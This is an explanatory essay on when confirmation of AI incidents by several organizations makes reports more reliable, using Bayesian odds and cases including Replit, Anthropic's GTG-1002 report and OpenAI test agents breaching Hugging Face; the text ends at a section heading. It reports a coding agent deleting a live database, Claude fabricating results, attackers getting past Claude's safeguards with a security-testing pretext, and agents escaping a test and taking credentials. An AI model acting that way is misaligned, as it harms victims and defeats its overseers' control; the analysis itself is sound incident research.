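# Confirmation of AI incidents by several organizations, and when it makes a report more reliable

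## What it means for an AI incident to be confirmed

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behavior or use caused harm, or in which the system did something unauthorized that could have caused harm. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database, the live data behind a service. In September 2026, the Australian government opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent entered government health portals. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects 253 such incidents, all first reported between January 2025 and October 2026.

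The public usually learns of an incident from one organization, such as the company that develops the model, a customer who lost data, or a security firm that investigated. That organization was close to the event, but it stands to gain or lose from how people understand it. Confirmation is a statement by a second organization that the first one's account, or part of it, is true. Journalists tend to write "confirmed" whether or not the second organization has information of its own. Sometimes it has only read what the first one published, and its confirmation adds nothing. When it has information that the first did not supply, its confirmation is corroboration, and readers have more evidence.

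Wang and colleagues had a language model check each of their 253 records against the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's postmortem (its written account of what went wrong), a security advisory or the victim's own account. Of these, 168 matched their source as written, and 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. Entirely wrong reports were therefore rare in this collection, but 30% of records had wrong details. A match with a company's postmortem is not corroboration, however, because the news story was often based on that postmortem.

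### Who can speak about an incident

| Organization | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, which develops the model | Prompts, outputs and account records, if it kept them; the model itself and its training data | What happened inside the victim's systems |
| Deployer, which uses the model in its own product or work | Its instructions to the model, the model's tool calls, its own logs | The model's internals; other customers' use |
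| Affected organization | Its server logs, its missing or altered files, its losses | Which model, if any, was at the other end, and who instructed it |
| Platform, which hosts accounts, code or messages | Logins, uploads and deletions on its service | Activity elsewhere |
| Evaluator, which tests models | The test setup and the transcript of the test | Effects outside the test |
| Security firm | What its clients show it | The provider's records; organizations that are not clients |
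| Government | What others brief it on or must report to it, and sometimes intelligence | The raw logs, unless it obtains them |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an invented case to show how much an investigator's access matters. A financial firm's AI assistant begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorized transaction. The provider can inspect the model and its training data, and traces the behavior with high confidence to poisoned examples in the data used to adapt the model. The firm can compare prompts, logs and tool calls, and can show that the suspicious document in the assistant's database does not reproduce the behavior by itself. Its confidence is medium. An outside regulator sees only what the assistant wrote and did, and then learns that the provider has already updated the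 model, so the regulator can't examine the version that misbehaved. It can say that harmful behavior occurred, but little about why.

All of them could truthfully announce that they had "confirmed the incident," but only the provider could speak confidently about the cause, and a provider has an interest in how the cause is reported. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the party that an incident hits first is often the least able to get the evidence that would explain it.

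Providers' records can also have gaps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) noted that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. A company that discovers an intrusion two months late may therefore find that the provider has no record of the sessions involved.

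### The parts of a claim

A headline such as "company X's AI hacked company Y" contains several claims, and different organizations can confirm different ones.

It is usually easiest to establish that something happened, since the affected organization can see its own missing files or strange logins. Establishing whether an AI did it is harder. Wang and colleagues found a headline claiming that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled 487 records of agent-related events in *The Agent Incident Registry* and flagged the AI's causal role as debatable in 113 of them.

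Whose model was used is a separate question, because a server log records addresses and commands but seldom shows which company's model composed them. The provider's account records can show this. They also help establish how far the AI acted without a human, which depends on the instructions it received. The traces on the victim's server may be identical whether a person approved every step or typed a single sentence at the start.

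Everyone may agree on the other facts of an incident without knowing how much harm followed. In June 2025, researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out confidential data without the user clicking on the malicious content. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Kumar and colleagues classify the event as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. They found harm to a real party in 81 (24%) of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted.

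Confirming that an incident happened is separate from confirming its cause. Replit's chief executive confirmed the database deletion, which settles that it happened. The published explanation was that the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by rebuilding the situation offline in two versions, identical except that the tests in one used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it. This result, obtained without Replit's logs, supports the explanation by showing that a shared database can lead to the same harm with today's models. It falls slightly short of showing that the shared database caused the deletion in July 2025.

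Some reporting schemes already record these matters separately. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a report form with entries for the model's name and version, its level of autonomy, the impact, and the suspected contributing factors.

### Independence and Bayes' rule

Suppose two organizations confirm the same part of a claim. Let A stand for "the claim is true," E₁ for the first organization's confirmation and E₂ for the second's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, gives the standard definition of independence for such reports:

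P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A)

P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A)

The vertical bar means "given." Once we know whether the claim is true or false, learning that one organization confirmed it does not change the probability that the other will. Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, citing a survey by James Van Cleve, finds versions of this idea in John Maynard Keynes in 1921 and L. Jonathan Cohen in 1976.

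Two independent confirmations are still related, because competent organizations that examine a real event will tend to agree that it happened. The definition excludes any other reason for them to agree. For AI incidents, the part of the definition about false claims matters most. If two organizations read the same faulty log and one confirms a false claim, the other is more likely to make the same mistake, so their confirmations are not independent.

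Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows what independence is worth. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% probability means odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. When confirmations are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply.

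In this example with invented numbers, a claim has a 20% chance of being true before anyone confirms it. Each organization confirms a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 30% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. One confirmation raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. Three independent confirmations multiply the odds by 27, which raises the probability to 87%. If the three organizations copied one source, they provide only one piece of evidence, and the probability is 43%.

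Readers rarely know which of these situations they are in. Say there is an even chance that every organization checked for itself and an even chance that all of them copied one source. For n confirmations the likelihood ratio is then

(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3ⁿ)

| Confirmations, none dissenting | Probability if independent | Probability if copied | Probability if either is equally likely | Likelihood ratio in that last case |
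|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% | 3.00 |
| 2 | 69% | 43% | 52% | 4.38 |
| 3 | 87% | 43% | 55% | 4.98 |
| 4 | 95% | 43% | 56% | 5.05 |
| 5 | 98% | 43% | 55% | 4.93 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 43% | 51% | 4.16 |

Doubt about whether the organizations copied a shared source removes most of the benefit of having several confirmations. The likelihood ratio also peaks at four confirmations and then falls, because organizations that check for themselves sometimes miss things. Even if the claim is true, ten of them would all confirm it only about 35% of the time, whereas organizations copying one source would always agree. Unbroken agreement is therefore evidence of copying. The probability that the organizations share one source rises from 50% at the outset to about 72% after three confirmations and 86% after ten. A single denial can make the claim more likely to be true, because it rules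 out exact copying. The claim has a 74% probability of being true when four organizations confirm it and a fifth denies it, compared with 55% when all five confirm it.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated the effect for police line-ups, among other cases. They used a 52% chance that a witness picks out a guilty suspect, taken from earlier experiments, and estimated a 13% chance for an innocent one. They then assumed that one line-up in a hundred has a hidden fault in its procedure that leads each witness to pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt begins to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. If only one line-up in ten thousand has the fault, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten in agreement are weaker evidence than three.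 Gunn and colleagues cite a rule of ancient Jewish law under which the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to condemn.

A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, called these conclusions mostly reasonable "if a bit exaggerated," but objected to the idea that a long run of agreeing witnesses is no better than a guess. That extreme result assumes that choices made in a faulty line-up carry no information about guilt. A shared source for an AI incident usually carries some information. In the table above, the probability falls toward 43% rather than back to 20%, because the ten copies still come from one source that is right more often than chance.

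### What agreeing witnesses can and cannot add

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story" can together make the story very probable. Olsson proved in 2002 that this has a limit. If reports are conditionally independent and none of them alone changes the probability of the story, then all of them together don't change it either. For example, reports from twelve websites with no access to any evidence don't make an incident more probable than a report from one such website does.

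What the witnesses agree on also matters. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in the book *Bayesian Epistemology* by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, discusses "too odd not to be true" reasoning, in which an implausible report from several independent witnesses can deserve more confidence than a plausible one. The rationale is that liars and guessers have many stories to choose from, so they are unlikely to pick the same strange one. Philosophers dispute how widely this reasoning applies. Olsson criticized Cohen's account of corroborating testimony, Bovens, Hartmann and two colleagues defended it, and Olsson replied that their defense had failed. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) adds that agreement on incidental details can support a claim even when neither testimony would alone.

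For AI incidents, such details are often indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as a network address or the fingerprint of a file. Two companies that say "an AI attacked us" could both be guessing. But if each had logged the same unusual file at matching times, before either spoke to the other, guesswork would be unlikely to explain the match.

### How confirmations come to depend on each other

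Reports most plainly fail to be independent when they share evidence. A provider, a newspaper and a ministry may all rely on one set of logs, and if somebody misread the logs, all three are wrong. Bovens and Hartmann found an exception in which two reports from a shared source confirm a claim more strongly than reports from separate ones. This can happen when unreliable sources answer at random, because a repeated answer then suggests that the source is reliable. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that real sources rarely fail like this. A faulty log tends to give the same wrong answer each time, just as a mistaken calculation does when someone repeats it on the same data. When Claveau modeled unreliable sources as consistently biased, fully separate sources confirmed a claim more strongly than fully shared ones, although exceptions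 returned when he allowed for degrees of independence.

In practice, sources that confirm an incident are usually only partly independent. When the OPERA physics experiment appeared to measure neutrinos traveling faster than light, a second group, ICARUS, could test the result with the same particle beam and a different detector. An error in the beam would have misled both groups, but the official explanation was a defect in OPERA's detector, which ICARUS did not share. The intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is similar because the platform and OpenAI each investigated it from their own side. Four laboratories that reported incidents used the same testing vendor, so their reports may have shared a source of error.

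Organizations may also share an informant. When three newspapers each cite a person familiar with the matter, they may be citing the same person. Automated summaries make this worse. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a study of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, warns of "source laundering," in which an AI-generated answer puts a publisher's name beside a paragraph without showing which sentence the publisher supports. The study gives its highest grade of evidence to attributable statements from the parties to an incident, regulators and similar bodies, though it acknowledges that participants wrote much of the public record. The grade is a sensible measure of a source's closeness to the event, but not of its independence.

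Organizations can share an interest without having any contact with each other. An AI provider and a firm that sells protection against AI attacks may both want the provider's model to seem formidable. Each is then more likely to endorse a dramatic claim that is false, and a reader who overlooks the shared motive will give their agreement too much weight.

Agreed wording is the last route to confirmation, and the hardest to see from outside. Before two companies publish a joint statement, their lawyers and press officers agree on sentences that both can accept. One company may have verified the intrusion and the other the account behind it, each relying on the other for the rest, and readers cannot tell from the signatures alone who checked what.

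Hudson is more skeptical and sees no special value in having several observers repeat one claim, since witnesses with good eyesight will all misread a trick license plate in the same way. Hudson would rather have each observer establish something different and then check whether the findings fit together. This goes too far as a general verdict, because independent repetition plainly helps in the worked example, but it is good advice for AI incidents. If a provider identifies the account and an affected organization dates the break-in, the public learns more than if two organizations only confirm that the incident happened.

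### Admissions, and the absence of confirmation

A statement against interest is an admission that harms the speaker's own interests. Companies often keep quiet about their failures, so an admission may be fairly unlikely even when the failure is real, but a company would hardly ever confess to a failure that did not occur. The likelihood ratio is high because its denominator is so small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provider would admit to a true incident half the time and to a false one 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 25, which raises the probability of the claim from 20% to 86%. One such admission is nearly as strong evidence as three independent confirmations by disinterested organizations.

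An admission may harm a provider's interests in some parts and serve them in others, so it helps to consider each part separately. A provider that says its model broke into another company's server admits that it failed to control the model, but it also advertises the model's capability. The same announcement may describe the damage as minimal, which serves the provider's interests.

The same calculation applies to silence. If an organization investigated, would normally have spoken, and did not confirm the incident, the likelihood ratio in the worked example is 0.1 ÷ 0.7, and the probability drops from 20% to about 3%. Most silence is weaker evidence, because the organization may have deleted its logs or never held any, its lawyers may have forbidden comment, or nobody may have asked. If it comments publicly on only one incident in five, whether or not the claims are true, its silence lowers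 the probability from 20% to 18%. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) analyzes a related case, in which weak evidence for a hypothesis makes it less probable because stronger evidence would have been easy to get. The same reasoning applies when a firm announces an AI-run attack but withholds every indicator of compromise, with no reason to keep them secret.

Seven of the incidents that Wang and colleagues checked were unconfirmed and only two were contradicted, and these counts should not be added together. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, does not require proof. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes its guide for editors, which defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event." *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gathers incidents that users posted online, scores each for credibility, and excludes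 those that score below 5 out of 9. Some of the remaining posts may be inauthentic. The study compares them to reports made through the British Yellow Card scheme, in which patients describe their own reactions to medicines. Those reports are useful even though nobody can vouch for every one.

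## A provider's report that others could not check: the espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on a group of spies it had caught using Claude. In September the group, which Anthropic named GTG-1002, had used Claude Code, a programming agent, to attack roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. In a shorter post published with the report, it said it had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored.

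The attackers first built a program that split each attack into small tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defenses. Claude then scanned networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

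Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned the accounts, notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It did not name any of the targets.

### Who else could have checked it

| Part of the claim | Who besides Anthropic could check it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Some intrusions succeeded | Each affected organization, for its own systems | Its own logs, and notice of when and where to look |
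| There were about 30 targets | The targets one by one, or an authority with the full list | The list |
| Claude did 80–90% of the work | An outside examiner, such as an auditor | Prompts, outputs and account records |
| A Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible | Intelligence agencies, and security firms that track the same group | The network addresses and account details behind the attribution |

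As of December 2026, nobody in the middle column appears to have published a confirmation based on evidence of their own.

The first row matters because a provider that counted break-ins from Claude's own messages would count too many. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how the group used Claude, and that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data." Claude had told the attackers that it held working passwords when it did not, and had presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic wrote that its investigation had "validated" the successful intrusions, but it did not explain how. The victims' server logs would have been the natural test.

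The same admission makes other parts of the report more believable. A company that wanted only to advertise its model would have little reason to mention that the model misled its users, or that attackers had used prompts to get past its safeguards. But other passages served Anthropic's interests. The report presents the attack as a milestone in what AI can do and recommends AI for defense, noting that Anthropic's investigators had used Claude extensively.

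### What indicators of compromise would have added

Investigators who publish a report on an intrusion usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces of the attack. Murray (2025) explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that attackers tend to reuse tools and computers, so the traces from one break-in can help identify others. An organization that finds the same traces in its own records can infer that the same campaign reached it too. Murray wrote that because Anthropic published no indicators, defenders could not tell whether they had been victims.

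Indicators would also have let outsiders test the report. If a company had found one of the listed addresses in logs from September 2025, it would have had evidence that Anthropic did not create, and its statement would have corroborated the report. Security firms could have compared the addresses with those used by Chinese groups they already tracked under other names.

A security specialist who writes as djnn, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, said such reports normally contain domain names, file fingerprints, the addresses phishing emails came from, and the attackers' tools. Anthropic described the tools only by type, such as "network scanners" and "password crackers."

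Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the company had given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others under information-sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public. Some of these organizations may have checked parts of the claim privately, but readers cannot count that as confirmation while the organizations say nothing. Their silence is only weak evidence against the claim, because such agreements often restrict what members may disclose.

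Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold victims' names but a weaker reason to withhold an attacker's network address, which seldom identifies a victim. The attackers relied on ordinary open-source tools, which may explain some of the missing technical detail. The fingerprint of a popular scanner would also match thousands of legitimate security tests, but addresses and dates would still have been useful.

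A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published a report on a group it called UTA0388. According to The Stack, Volexity provided indicators for the group and concluded with high confidence that the group used language models. Volexity inferred this from the attackers' nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of their campaigns, and it cautioned that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. Unlike Anthropic, Volexity could not see the model's work, but it could give outsiders evidence of the attack, of which Anthropic shared almost none.

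### What the critics disputed

Most well-known critics did not deny that somebody had misused Claude. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators, that existing defenses could already detect the techniques, and that defenders could not act on anything in it. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), he added that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here." These criticisms are compatible with every fact Anthropic reported, since Anthropic itself said the group relied overwhelmingly on standard tools.

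Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, came closer to rejecting the whole account. He accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, and told a US senator that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. Daniel Card, another security researcher, dismissed the report as marketing, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Both criticisms concern Anthropic's motive, which is a reason to want more evidence from the company but does not show that the attack never took place. LeCun had a motive too, because Meta competed with Anthropic and released open models.

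The most substantial criticism concerned how autonomous the attack had been. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can." He asked why the models obeyed them 90% of the time when everyone else got "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips." Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the incident looked like "a hybrid model," with the AI coordinating the work under human direction. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know how often people had stepped in and which tasks AI had sped up beyond what standard tools could do.

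Tentler's argument has held up the least well. According to Anthropic, Claude gave the attackers many false results, but the attackers had built software to keep it working anyway. In December 2025 the investor Michael Coates, a former security chief at Twitter, told Congress about a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network. Results like the study's make Anthropic's account more plausible, but they cannot confirm what happened in this campaign.

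Mitrokotsa's and Easterly's doubts are harder to answer, because Anthropic never made clear what its percentage measured. It referred at different times to "tactical operations," "total effort" and "the campaign." In one of its two worked examples, Claude ran for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude ran for two to six hours and the person spent five to twenty minutes. People therefore accounted for between about 1% and 14% of the time in these examples. That excludes the time spent building the framework, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part of the system and was built by people. Klein estimated that the operation would otherwise have needed a team of about ten, and said that this was why Anthropic had not called it fully automatic.

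Anthropic also argued that the pace of the requests proved the AI was acting autonomously. No person can type several requests per second, so software must have been sending them, but the pace does not show how many decisions people had already written into that software.

The attribution raises separate doubts. Klein cited infrastructure and behavior that overlapped with earlier Chinese state groups, and targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was further evidence he could not disclose. The working hours are the weakest of these clues, because a private contractor would keep them too and an impostor could imitate them. The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence, but outsiders cannot evaluate it without the addresses.

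Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model over a Chinese one, and suggested that the hackers wanted the US government to notice. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation as groundless, according to the Japanese website 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"). A government accused of spying would probably deny it whether or not it was guilty, so readers can learn very little from the denial.

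### Repetition by other organizations

Within a month, Anthropic's account had some official backing. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) invited Anthropic to testify, in a letter that took its facts from Anthropic's report. At the hearing, Logan Graham of Anthropic repeated the main claims under oath (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Lawmakers of both parties treated the attack as established, and Coates cited the report as a real-world example. The oath gave Graham more to lose by making a false statement, but it did not add a second observer.

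MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains a widely used catalog of attack techniques, gave the campaign an entry that lists more than twenty techniques and cites the same reference for all of them. In June 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) added that the attackers, GTG-1002, had used 30 techniques and had run Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. Verizon included some results from that study in its annual report on data breaches. All three authors work for Anthropic, so the added detail comes from the original source. The AI Incident Database has 34 reports on file for the incident, a count that measures how much attention it received.

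Copying also spread an error. Anthropic's post first gave the speed of the attack as "thousands of requests per second," which the company corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. By then *Anthropic's AI disclosure*, a column in SC Media by the founder of a security company, had repeated the original figure and asked how the attackers could have paid for so many requests. The column's figure came from Anthropic, so it did not independently confirm the speed.

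Other writers introduced errors. CyberScoop's article opened by saying that the group had breached at least 30 organizations, but Anthropic had said that the group targeted about 30 and succeeded in a few cases. Coates's written testimony placed the targets "across the United States," and Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* mentioned about 30 US targets. Anthropic had described targets in several countries.

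The closest thing to government confirmation concerns a different case. In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard (2026), the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate that "cyber actors" had used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. This appears to be GTG-2002, an operation Anthropic (2025) disclosed that August and attributed to cybercriminals. In her written statement, Gabbard does not mention GTG-1002 or cite any intelligence on the extortion case, so she too may be relying on Anthropic's account. Defense One (2026) reported that she had described a "China-run" operation, but her written statement names no country.

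### When a second company holds its own evidence

A second company contributed to an earlier disclosure. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI published coordinated reports on five state-linked groups that had used OpenAI's models, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups used the models for modest tasks such as research, translation and fixing code, and OpenAI closed their accounts.

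OpenAI held the account records and the users' prompts. Microsoft had followed the groups for years through its security business and knew their servers, malware and usual targets, but it could not see their conversations with the model. OpenAI's records alone would have shown only a suspicious customer. The attribution drew on evidence from both companies, which made it stronger than a claim by either one alone.

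Yet the companies were far from independent. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, hosted its models and sold products built on them. Both stood to gain from concluding that the models had given attackers only limited help, so their agreement on that point deserves less weight than their agreement on who the users were. They also published too little for outsiders to tell which company had first linked each account to a group.

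Anthropic's 2025 report had no partner in Microsoft's position, but its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, came closer to having one. It describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that attacked more than 20 organizations and took over the Wi-Fi systems of hotel suppliers to reach hotel guests. Microsoft had published its own investigation of the hotel attacks that July. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reported that Microsoft linked the attacks to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

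Two companies that observed the operation from different positions thus described the same method of attack. Anthropic knew of Microsoft's findings when it wrote that its attribution was consistent with public reporting, so its attribution may depend partly on Microsoft's. Microsoft had also announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The evidence for Claude's part in the operation still comes from Anthropic's records.

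The 2026 report also gives outsiders more to check, because Anthropic published indicators for several cases. Those for a network of fraudulent dating apps include domain names, the network address of a proxy server and the identifiers of two mobile apps. An app store or a security firm can look these up without Anthropic's help. Martin found that security experts had largely applauded the report, although it gave no overall figures on misuse. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, expected some press coverage to leave out that the misuse was known only because Anthropic had investigated it. He also warned that companies would stop sharing such findings unless they had an incentive or were required to continue.

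None of this helps confirm the report on GTG-1002. The new report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and mentions the earlier campaign only as background. Anthropic now calls that campaign "suspected state-sponsored," which is more cautious than Graham's earlier statement to Congress that the Chinese Communist Party had sponsored the group.

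## Hugging Face and OpenAI: two investigations that met

In July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the AI was its own. Unlike the espionage campaign of 2025, this incident left evidence with two companies, and each could publish what it found.

### What each company knew before July 20

In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face wrote that an autonomous agent system had spent a weekend inside part of its production infrastructure, the live systems behind the site. The agent system had reached some internal datasets and taken several credentials, the passwords and tokens that programs use to identify themselves. Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, replaced the stolen credentials, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

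Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. It suggested a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions, and both guesses were wrong. But it also wrote that the attacker's software appeared to be built on a framework for security research, which was close to the truth. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* noted that the company had not publicly attributed the attack.

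OpenAI's account comes mainly from its August 26 technical report. On July 17, the company contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity on one of OpenAI's internal servers. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory software and supplied software packages to research computers. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, which OpenAI was running with some safeguards turned off. They began stopping the test that afternoon and at first saw no connection to Hugging Face.

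In its first announcement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the attack on Hugging Face and added that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally." The alert concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had detected the Hugging Face attack.

### How the two inquiries met

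OpenAI gives this sequence for July 20:

1. Its responders had found that the agents were storing files in an account at an outside service, which OpenAI does not name and calls Organization 1.
2. They preserved the files and found Hugging Face credentials among them.
3. They contacted Hugging Face about the credentials.
4. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion it had announced on July 16.
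5. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had turned up the host name (the network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server, and the same account at Organization 1.

OpenAI wrote that the credentials made it "possible" that the companies were investigating one incident, and that the host name and the account strengthened the connection. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) gives a similar account of the credentials, but it is based on a talk by OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference, so both versions come from OpenAI. Hugging Face clearly accepted the conclusion, however. Its chief executive contributed a statement to OpenAI's announcement the next day, and its own later timeline attributes the attack to an OpenAI test.

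### Why the matching details are strong evidence

Hugging Face's disclosure of July 16 did not include the credentials, the account or the host name. OpenAI had read it by July 17, so its responders may have suspected a connection sooner, but they could not have learned from it which details would match. Hugging Face had also replaced the two credentials before OpenAI asked about them, and that action would have been much harder to adjust to fit OpenAI's story than a recollection.

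Two facts weaken the matching credentials as evidence. Hugging Face had begun replacing many credentials as a precaution, so it might have replaced these two even if the intruder had never used them. OpenAI's agents had also found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, where another attacker could have found them too. OpenAI does not say whether the two matching credentials were among the 14.

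The shared account at Organization 1 does not fully remove this doubt. Some of its files were publicly accessible, so a stranger could in principle have copied credentials from it and then attacked Hugging Face. This would explain both matches, so their likelihood ratios should not simply be multiplied. The host name is harder to explain this way, because it belonged to a server inside OpenAI and an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to leave it in the evidence.

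Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 1% chance before the comparison that OpenAI's agents were Hugging Face's intruder. The credentials and the account would both match 80% of the time if the agents were the intruder and 2% of the time if they weren't, a ratio of 40. The host name would match 60% of the time if the agents were the intruder and 0.2% of the time if they weren't, a ratio of 300. Matching credentials and account raise the probability from 1% to 29%, and a matching host name then raises it to 99%. The combined ratio is 12,000, and it would take nine independent confirmations with a ratio of 3 each, like those in the earlier example, to exceed it.

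The calculation depends on the companies having gathered these details separately. If Hugging Face had published them on July 16, anyone falsely claiming responsibility could have matched them all, and the ratio would have been close to 1.

OpenAI's announcement was also a statement against interest, although it called the attack "unprecedented" and said it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities." But Hugging Face had already described the attack's speed and scale before it knew whose model was involved.

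### What each organization established

In this table, "contact" means the exchange between OpenAI and Hugging Face on July 20.

| Organization | What it established | Records it used | Before or after contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | An AI agent system entered its production systems and took credentials | The agent's logs from an outside computer, and its own platform logs | Before; it published a fuller timeline afterward |
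| OpenAI | Its agents had escaped a test and held Hugging Face credentials; later, which models took part and how | Security alerts, preserved files, and transcripts of the tests | It found the credentials before; it made the connection and completed the reconstruction afterward |
| JFrog | Its product was the one the agents exploited, and the flaws were real | OpenAI's reports of the flaws, and its own software | OpenAI reported one flaw on July 6; JFrog's public confirmation came after |
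| Modal | The agents used a customer's computing environment, but did not breach Modal's platform | Not stated | Its public statement came after |
| CrowdStrike | OpenAI's "key findings" were valid, according to OpenAI | Not stated | OpenAI first mentioned its work after |

SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* called Hugging Face's disclosure "the victim's view" and said OpenAI had "filled in the part Hugging Face couldn't." JFrog and Modal could each confirm a smaller part of the incident.

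Willison (2026) pointed out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes list eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff. JFrog also worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws. This confirms that the agents had a way out of the test environment, but JFrog can't confirm what they did with it, because OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory and held the records.

Modal rents out computing power. Its technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a customer had left a computing environment open to anyone on the internet and that the agents had used it. This corroborates the claim that the agents attacked Hugging Face from an outside computer. Bubna also said in the statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced, that nobody had compromised Modal's own platform. Modal has an interest in saying this, and OpenAI's report supports it partly by quoting Modal.

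### Comparing the two timelines

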